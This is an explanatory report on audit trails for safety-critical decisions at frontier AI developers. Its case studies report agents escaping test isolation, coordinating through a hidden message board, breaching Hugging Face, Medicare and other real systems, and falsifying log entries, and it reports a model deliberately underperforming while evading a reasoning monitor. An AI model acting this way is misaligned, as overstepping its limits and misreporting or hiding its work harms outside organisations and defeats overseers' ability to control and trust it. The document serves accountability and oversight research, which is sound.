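# Audit trails for safety-critical decisions in AI development

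## What a safety audit trail is and why AI developers are asked to keep one

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later reconstruct and check them. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such records, and since 2020 researchers have asked AI developers to keep one too. The request matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. The record would cover how a company trained and tested a model, who approved its release, and which risks the approvers knew about and accepted.

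At present, outsiders often cannot establish these things. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, only partly explains who decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, and on what evidence. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An internal Safeguards Report informed a recommendation by the company's Safety Advisory Group, and then a determination by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient. The public gets only a summary of the report, because some of its details could help attackers. The passage gives no names and no date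 for the determination, and it doesn't state whether anyone in the group disagreed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, gives no names either.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the Trump administration had also reviewed Astra before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The review took place under a voluntary framework that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. The White House has not published the framework, so it is largely unclear how officials conduct these reviews. OpenAI may well hold a complete internal account of all this, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it does.

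### Where safety decisions fall

A release is only the most visible of several points at which a developer makes a decision that affects safety. The first is the training run, in which software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using very large amounts of data. The developer has to decide whether to start the run, which data to leave out and how to supervise the process. An example of a decision about supervision is Astra, which OpenAI told reporters was its first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

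During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Each one is a model that staff can test and an intruder can steal, so someone must decide who may use it and how to protect it. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them.

Developers then run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Interpreting the results takes a good deal of judgement. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra had 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%. OpenAI also computes a second score that counts every refusal as a success, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra reached 90% on that score, and OpenAI went by it rather than the lower one.

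Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. It can be as risky as public release when the model writes and runs code on the company's own systems. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. It also paused any work that did not comply with the new safeguards.

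At public release, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users, according to the CBS News article *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain gave reasons, but the statement CBS News quoted doesn't include a figure for the bar or for how far short the model fell.

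Developers keep making safety decisions after release, as they patch models, change safeguards and build new products on them. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A reader comparing an old card with a new one therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model or the test changed.

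### System cards, engineering logs, decision records and audit trails

People often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to know what a developer has on file.

A system card is an account that the developer chooses to give, usually at release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents "curated and static" and says that they typically summarise a system at one release point and that staff often compile them by hand from internal notes and dashboards. By contrast, software writes an engineering log automatically as work proceeds, recording the settings, data versions, code versions and scores of each run. Engineers keep these logs to reproduce results and find faults, but according to the same paper, the logs often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and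 why.

A decision record states who decided what, when, on what evidence, and with what reasons and conditions. It matters most when the decision is a risk acceptance, meaning that the company goes ahead without having removed a known risk, or a waiver, meaning a permitted departure from one of its own safety rules. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), justifying a deployment means documenting and validating the reasoning for going ahead in light of the risk evaluation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats board and committee minutes as a separate class of evidence from code-change logs and evaluation results. An auditor would read the minutes to find out whether a deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent, which test scores cannot show.

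An audit trail links all of these. For the biological test, the system card gives the two scores. An engineering log would record the model's answers to the 60 questions, the date, and the exact checkpoint that OpenAI tested. A decision record would name the person who ruled that the higher score should govern and give the reason. With an audit trail, a reviewer could trace the release approval back to the score, and the score back to the checkpoint, to find out whether OpenAI released the model it tested.

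*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability as a principle for AI agents, under which developers would log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning so that others can reconstruct what it did. Those logs record the conduct of a product, whereas the audit trail discussed here records the conduct of the company. Agent logs can become part of the company's trail when they are used as evidence for a decision, as when OpenAI cited a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it.

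### Where the proposal came from

The idea entered the AI debate as a response to ethics principles that many companies had published but nobody could enforce. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who board an aeroplane trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not the maker's publicity about safety. The paper argues that AI developers should likewise make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely.

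The run-up to OpenAI's Astra release shows the difference such evidence would make. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. An outsider with the records of those tests could assess this claim, but without them would have to take OpenAI's word for it.

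Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails as one of ten mechanisms, but called this one "not yet a mature mechanism" for AI. One precedent they had in mind was the flight data recorder on commercial aircraft, which captures many types of data every second. The other was IEC 61508, a basic functional safety standard followed in industries such as nuclear power. It is accompanied by detailed traceability requirements, under which a reviewer must be able to trace the safety requirements to the software design and the design to the tests. They noted that AI developers already had code changes and logs of training runs from which to build something similar, but no standard for doing so. They asked standards bodies to write one with academia and industry and to publish it free of charge.

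The traceability rules are closer to what a frontier developer would need than the better-known precedent, the flight recorder. A flight recorder captures what an aircraft did in the air, but not why the manufacturer judged it fit to fly. The 2020 definition is closer to the flight recorder, since it describes a log of steps in a system's operation "and potentially also in design and testing", although the same passage allows that a trail could include the institutional work of defining a system's purpose.

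A year later, many of the same people returned to the subject in the journal *Science*. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued that external auditors can do their work only if developers keep a trail documenting how they built a system and what it did. They asked for a collective effort to produce "widely accessible and free standards". Rivals who agree on a common standard may break antitrust law, but experience elsewhere suggested to them that this problem is manageable if governments mandate the standard, or if industry develops it voluntarily in an open process or makes it accessible on fair terms.

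In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues defined an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one in which later alterations can be detected) that links technical events to approvals, waivers and signed statements, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. Their design puts human decisions, which now tend to be scattered across tickets and email threads, in the same record as the technical events. They also wrote a small open-source program to show that ordinary training software can feed such a record with few changes to the code.

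It is a proof of concept, far removed from the work of a frontier developer. The two cases that motivate the design are a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-taking assistant. The paper gives a few paragraphs to the training of a new large model, the stage of most interest here, though these include approvals to begin large-scale training and decisions to release. The paper has no trial with real auditors, and Ojewale and colleagues ask for field experiments on whether having a trail changes anyone's behaviour.

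Recent papers have strengthened the case for asking developers to keep audit trails. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers state which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. It found that developers keep discretion at key decision points, that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions, and that some commitments have weakened over time without clear justification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, because companies otherwise end up "grading their own homework". Such auditors would need records to examine. However, Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail moves the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to the developer, and that a company could use detailed logs to monitor its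 own staff.

### Three tests for a record

Anyone who designs or evaluates a safety audit trail can ask whether it contains what a reviewer needs and whether omissions or later changes would be detectable.

First, an audit trail should contain enough for a reviewer to trace a decision to the people who made it, the evidence they had and the conditions they set. By this test, the Astra system card documents scores fairly well but approvals badly.

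The card documents later changes better than one might expect, because it opens with a dated change log. On 22 September OpenAI noted there that it had revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding a misconfiguration. On 9 September it noted that it had removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion, though readers can no longer see the plot there. But OpenAI writes the change log, and nothing in the card would reveal an edit that the company chose not to list. The concern is realistic, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is an attempt to measure undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks. With a tamper-evident record, any reviewer could detect such an edit without relying on the company to disclose it.

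It is harder to show that an audit trail is complete, meaning that the company recorded everything it should have. Some gaps are visible because somebody wrote them down. The Astra card, for example, includes a note that the UK's AI Security Institute could not finish its agentic tests of how well overseers can monitor the model. A test that a company ran and never mentioned leaves no such note. Brundage and colleagues had already remarked, when discussing the sharing of AI incidents, that demonstrating completeness would take additional mechanisms. The 2026 design does not solve this problem either. Its integrity check can confirm that nobody has altered or cut the log since the entries went in, but it still succeeds if nobody logged an evaluation in the first place. Ojewale and colleagues accordingly claim only that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log".

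A record could satisfy all three tests and still document a mistake. It can show that the right people met, read the right report and signed in the right order, which is evidence that they made the decision properly but doesn't establish that the decision was right. Similarly, Ojewale and colleagues point out that a trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another.

A further reason for caution is that an AI model under test can affect the evidence. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do worse than it could on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model. OpenAI does not claim that Astra does this unprompted, but it concluded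 that if the model did try to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In that case, an audit trail would accurately record a misleadingly low score and who relied on it.

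## Four disputed episodes and the records that could settle them

Outsiders have tried to reconstruct safety decisions at frontier developers, mostly after something went wrong. Four episodes between 2022 and 2026, three at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, show how much they could learn. The earliest is a dispute over whether anyone approved certain releases. In the other three, the companies' own models broke into outside systems, and there were plenty of software logs but little information about what people decided.

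### OpenAI's releases of 2022 and 2023

In these years OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. Two former employees testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that releases had bypassed the company's approval process, or that someone had tried to make one bypass it. Musk argued in the trial that the company had let its for-profit arm overshadow its charitable mission.

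Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the company launched test versions of ChatGPT in India through its partnership with Microsoft without initial safety or board approval, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* identifies the product as GPT-4 and lists the launch among the red flags that led OpenAI's non-profit board to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handles safety better than Musk's company xAI, but that comparison has no bearing on whether anyone approved the launch in India.

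Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. This account comes from a news aggregator's summary, AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* supports it only in general terms, reporting that Murati said Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and defended himself as honest and trustworthy, according to the Associated Press's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

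If Murati is right, Altman relied on a waiver nobody had granted. If she is wrong, someone on the legal team gave an opinion she didn't know about. The safety board's dated decisions and the legal team's advice would settle most of this. Testimony is a poor substitute because the witnesses were recalling events from about three years earlier, in a trial where each side attacked the other's trustworthiness.

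The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit was about the company's mission and structure, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the safety board approved any particular release. It also remains unclear whether the board later reviewed the Indian test versions, and which lawyer, if any, Altman had consulted.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

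The models that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were being tested on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can attack computer systems. They ran as agents, able to use software tools and work for long periods on their own, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a timeline reconstructed from its logs. The table below shows what the agents did alongside what OpenAI's staff knew or did at the time.

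| Date (2026) | Agents | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Use a shared internal service to pass messages and reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator control of the service | Responders investigate an alert and trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overload the service until it fails | Responders find the takeover, rebuild the service and block the known routes |
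| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8–13 July | Reach the internet again, then break into Hugging Face | No detection |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a breach; OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Break further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert fires; responders start stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
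| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

Detection took eleven days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and more than three weeks from the alert of 27 June. The advice to let the run continue was in effect a risk acceptance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

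By 27 June, responders had worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board. OpenAI writes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board, and of how much the agents' communication mattered, during the repairs of 5 and 6 July. This is useful for designing audit trails because the company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it before testing resumed.

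Hugging Face had good records of its own and reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But it couldn't tell from them who was behind the attack, and had reported it to the police without knowing, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies identified the source only when they compared findings on 20 July. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

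OpenAI also let three outside investigators spend six days at its offices. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could follow how the agents divided up work and why individual agents took part, and concluded that the main motive was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

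The investigation got this far partly because METR questioned the sample it was given. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, traced them back to their senders, and estimated that the transcripts now covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

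Even so, the records had weaknesses that an ordinary company archive would not have. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the log showed a different command from the one they ran, though METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so METR could not rule out tampering, though it considered it unlikely. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading, and could not be sure that its summaries were honest. These problems suggest that an audit trail has to be protected from the models under test as well as from the company's staff.

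The investigators learned much less about the people involved, because they had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models and the evaluation. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, although METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, but admitted that it had kept in mind the risk of deterring companies from inviting investigators in future. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the discussion site LessWrong objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation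 Safety Board has after an air crash. The criticism seems fair as it applies to the decisions of OpenAI's staff, though METR's access was good enough to make its findings about the agents' behaviour credible.

The remaining question is who approved the test conditions. OpenAI says it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and that network restrictions varied between workloads. In its description of the set-up, it doesn't identify who chose the restrictions for this workload, or who judged the isolation strong enough to make up for the missing filters. It is also unclear who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken over part of the environment. In its improvement plan, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, notifying affected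 parties and approving restoration, which suggests these rights were not clear enough in July.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on the first day they found enough to stop all cyber evaluations. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. On 27 July Anthropic informed Irregular, the partner company whose test environments were involved, and began contacting the three organisations. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

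The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months because everyone involved believed the test machines had no internet connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, which led to a faulty configuration. The instructions to the models contained the same error, so when Claude came across real systems, it initially treated them as part of the exercise. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, and neither company had reviewed the transcripts or network logs closely enough to notice. No victim complained, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions.

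In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. It did this over four runs, and in each of them it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. Anthropic had the transcripts for months and found this evidence within about a day of looking. Storing transcripts is of limited use if nobody has the job of reading them.

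The review established which models were involved, roughly what each had done, and in how many runs (six), but the total depends on which runs Anthropic chose to search. Anthropic also judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. An outsider would have to read the transcripts to assess that view. At the time of the disclosure, Anthropic was discussing a review with METR and had promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript.

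Much less is known about the misunderstanding itself. Anthropic does not say who was responsible for checking the connection or what the two companies had agreed in writing. It refers to a "blameless postmortem culture", the practice in software engineering of examining a failure without assigning fault to individuals. This practice makes sense because people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment. But a company can leave names out of its public account and still keep them in a record that a reviewer can consult.

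### The Medicare portal

The fourth episode involves an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's national health insurance scheme, Medicare. On 23 November 2026 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the following sequence, in Australian time:

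- 19 June, between 4 and 5 am (still 18 June in the United States): the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally, after a review spanning billions of training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September, 2:42 am: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2:12 pm: the agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
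- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a security flaw.
- 19 September: word reaches the Prime Minister's office, nine days after the email.

OpenAI learned of the breach in mid-August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date as 11 August, which fits the tabled documents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the delay between breach and notification was 84 days, but it was 83 in a single time zone, because 18 June is the American date of the breach and 10 September is the Australian date of the notification. The four weeks between OpenAI's internal note and its email matter more than the total delay.

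OpenAI has offered several explanations for those weeks. A spokesperson said the company had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it is better to inform people early with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said he thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

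These explanations are plausible and consistent with each other. But they describe what "the company" or "people" were thinking, without identifying who chose to wait or whether anyone argued for telling Australia sooner. It is also unclear how far up the company the news had gone. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Altman may not have known about it then. A dated note of when the security team briefed him would resolve this.

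The public knows to the minute when a Services Australia employee opened the email because a senator could ask for the government's messages and a minister tabled them. No comparable release has made OpenAI's internal messages public, so the public has only one date and some recollections for OpenAI's four weeks.

The gap matters because the developer may be the only party that knows a breach has occurred. Kwon agreed that this breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. The company has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, it is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, covering tests going back to November 2025. Real-time monitoring is faster than searching old records. Kwon told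 the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and that this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

### What a record must answer

A reviewer of any of these episodes would need answers to five questions, which come before any choice of the exact fields in a decision record.

1. Who knew? A log of alerts shows that a monitoring tool worked. To be useful to a reviewer, it also has to show who received each alert and whom they told. Otherwise nobody can find the point at which OpenAI's knowledge of the message board stopped travelling upwards.

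2. When did they know? The event, the first sign of it, the moment when staff understood it and the moment when they told others can be months apart. Each needs its own timestamp, in one time zone.

3. What were they shown? Later investigations add hindsight, so the record has to preserve the evidence as it stood at the time. The advice of 27 June looks different depending on whether the on-call staff had read the agents' messages or only a line in an alert.

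4. Who could have stopped it? The record should name the person with authority to halt a test before the test begins. When a partner runs the environment, as Irregular did for Anthropic, it should also show which company has to check that the isolation works.

5. Who decided to tell outsiders, and who decided to wait? Waiting is easy to leave out, because a team can put off a notification for four weeks without anyone ever making a formal decision. A rule that someone must sign for each further delay would create an entry where there would otherwise be none.

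## What to record about training runs and evaluations

Most decisions in a developer's audit trail concern a specific model and set of test results. Unless the record identifies both exactly, a reviewer can see who approved a release but can't tell which model and results they approved. Designers therefore have to specify the technical entries before the decision entries that refer to them.

### The 2026 design and its core fields

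Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail into three layers, which they call capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small programs called emitters run inside the tools that engineers already use. When the training software saves a checkpoint, for example, an emitter writes an entry with the code version, the data version, the settings and the latest scores. Staff use a short form to add entries for approvals, waivers and signed statements. The store layer is an append-only log, so new entries go at the end and old ones stay as they are. The use layer is an interface where an auditor can check that the log is intact, list every entry about one model in time order, compare two versions, or export entries for an investigation. Each export can create its own entry, so the log also records who looked at what.

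All entries share the same twelve core fields, which the table lists with invented values for saving a checkpoint. Two of the fields are hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data change.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| `event_id` | A unique label, so that other entries can refer to this one | e-20417 |
| `timestamp` | Date and time in a standard format | 14 March 2026, 02:10:07 UTC |
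| `system` | The system the entry comes from | Training cluster 2 |
| `actor` | The person or program that acted | Training job 88 |
| `event_type` | The kind of event | Checkpoint saved |
| `model_id` | The model concerned | Model X, step 120,000 |
| `dataset_id` | The version of the data | Mixture 14 |
| `deployment_id` | The particular place where a model is in use | Empty |
| `details` | Anything else, in free form | Settings, scores, hash of the saved file |
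| `prev_hash` | The hash of the previous entry | 9c41… |
| `curr_hash` | A hash of this entry and the previous hash together | 07be… |
| `sig` | An optional digital signature by the writer | Signature of the training system |

The identifiers make the log searchable, and they have to be precise. If a developer gives every checkpoint of a model the same `model_id`, nobody can tell from a test entry which checkpoint the staff tested. The core also has no field for the individual test run or the state of the safeguards. Both would have to go under `details`, where an engineer can easily leave them out. Ojewale and colleagues allow for this by letting each sector add a "profile", a set of extra required fields and rules. One of their examples is a rule that the log must contain an approval before it can record a deployment. They do not supply a profile for frontier development, which would need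 its own required fields for training runs and evaluations.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library that plugs into common training software to log fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) and into a web server to log requests once a model is in use. They describe the overhead as modest but give no measurements. They did not test the library on a frontier-scale run, in which many programs would write to the log at once, and they leave the problem of coordinating those programs to future research. They also did not test it with real auditors, so the library is only weak evidence that such a log would work at a frontier developer.

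### Training runs

Developers should write the first entry before the run starts. It should name the person who authorised the run and give the date, the purpose, and the amount of computing they agreed to. Without an agreed amount, a run that grew to ten times its planned size would still look authorised. Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to include waivers for particular data sources, such as permission to use a collection with unclear licensing.

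The entry also needs to identify the code and the data. Engineers often refer to code by a name such as "main", which points to whatever version is newest, so the entry has to give the identifier of one fixed version. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends an automatic check that fails any run whose record contains a movable name. For the data, a reviewer needs the sources, how the company collected them, the licence terms, the filters it applied and the resulting version. The filters matter for safety because some developers remove dangerous material, and a reviewer can check that they did so only if the log shows which filter ran on which data. The evidence list in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes logs of the data's origin and chain of custody, and the version history of the training code and configuration files.

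The log should also keep a running total of the computing used, which a reviewer can later compare with hardware usage. This total can also determine when safety work is due. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, calls for quick evaluations each time "effective compute" doubles. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as from more hardware. If the algorithms stay the same, a run that grows from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations doubles three times, so a reviewer should find three sets of quick evaluations. The template has other triggers, including the end of each phase of later training and the moment before new teams or new tools get access to the model. Each of these needs a dated entry so that a reviewer can check whether the evaluation was on time.

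For each checkpoint, the log needs the file's hash and storage location, the running total of compute, and who can use the checkpoint. Long runs sometimes stop, for instance when hardware fails, and resume from an earlier checkpoint. The log should record the cause of each interruption and the checkpoint from which training resumed. An unexplained nine-day gap could mean a faulty network, a pause over a safety concern, or nine days of training that the company didn't log.

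Changes made during the run are easier to miss, and some affect safety. An engineer might drop a data filter, or change what the training process rewards. METR's template has management ask whether the company has trained against its models' written reasoning, which could make the reasoning harder to monitor, and which worrying behaviours staff noticed and trained away before release. Both belong in the log when they happen. If a model deceived its testers in March and further training removed the behaviour in April, the released model will look as though it never had the problem. Ojewale and colleagues' examples of training events include the start of a run, checkpoints and evaluations, but no interruptions or changes of this kind, so a frontier developer would have to add them.

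Fine-tuning after the main run needs its own entries, each naming the parent checkpoint, the dataset and the new checkpoint, so that a reviewer can trace a released model back to the original run. If the company used human feedback, Ojewale and colleagues would also log where the feedback came from and what the company built from it, such as a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Versions that a company fine-tunes to refuse less, so that testers can measure what the model can do, need entries too.

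A developer will want to keep much of this out of a log that outsiders may read, including weights, training data, source code and the questions in a weapons test. The log can hold hashes of these secret files instead. If a dispute arises, the reviewer examines the file in a controlled setting, computes its hash and compares it with the logged one. A match is strong evidence that the file is the one the company logged. Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing signed pointers, which give an entry's location and a few harmless fields, so that another organisation can confirm the link without seeing the content.

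Reviewers need to read who authorised a run, when it stopped and why, so those entries must be in plain text rather than hashed, behind access controls if necessary. A hash alone also protects short or predictable content poorly. If the secret is a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the secret before hashing and keep that string with the secret. The same weights saved in a different file format produce a different hash, so the entry for a weights hash must include the format.

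### Evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for public reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the fullest list of what an evaluation entry should contain. It was developed with advice from 23 experts. Under the standard, a developer states which version of the model it tested and whether that version is identical to the one it released. An internal log can also give the checkpoint's hash. When staff reach a model through an online service, the log should also show which model answered, because the service may not use exactly the one they requested.

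The standard also requires developers to say which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to get round them and, where it affected the result, how often the model refused. Refusals can lower a score, as they did in Astra's biological test, but safeguards don't always have that effect. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards did better than the one without, possibly because the training that removes refusals had damaged the model's performance.

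The entry also needs the prompts, the tools the model could use, the limits on time and length, and the software that ran the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results. As an example of what happens when this context is missing, it cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the test software. The format records whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, and it marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults.

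Scoring can change a result after the model has finished, for example if a company corrects its answer key or uses another model as the grader. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to identify the grading model, partly because researchers have found that automated graders favour models from their own family. The safest approach is to log answers and grades separately, so that a new grade adds an entry without replacing the old one. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on particle physics, similarly stores the grading criteria and checking code with each revised grade.

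Every run needs its own entry, because repeated trials with the same settings can produce different outputs and fail for different reasons. Batzner and colleagues give each run a random identifier, which keeps repeated and contradictory results visible side by side. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends creating the record when the run starts and adding hashes of the outputs afterwards, so that an aborted run leaves an incomplete entry. *JudgeArena* (2026) uses row counts to flag results files that a crash or a filter has shortened. None of these methods detects a run that someone started outside the logging software.

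Developers should log the threshold before any scores. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) likewise includes reporting commitments that evaluators make before using the test. The entry should also name the people who interpreted the result. Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, developers also report how much time these people had before deployment and any notable disagreement among them.

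### An example with five scores

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions about a dangerous skill. Under its rules, a score of 50% should raise an alarm, which means adding safeguards before release. Staff try five configurations.

| Run | Safeguards | Web search | Prompt | Attempts per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | No | Standard | 1 | 31% |
| 2 | Off | No | Standard | 1 | 38% |
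| 3 | Off | Yes | Standard | 1 | 44% |
| 4 | Off | Yes | Improved | 1 | 47% |
| 5 | Off | Yes | Improved | 10, best one counts | 52% |

The average across the five configurations is 212 ÷ 5, or 42.4%. The company could truthfully report that figure against a threshold of 50%, and most readers would conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. A reviewer with the full log would see that run 5 did cross it, and that the score rose every time the testers gave the model more help, which suggests that a more determined effort might push it higher.

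The average is a poor guide here because it depends on which configurations the company chose to include. It would be 45.3% without run 1 and 40.5% if a second run like run 1 were added. A person trying to misuse the model would look for the best configuration and keep using it.

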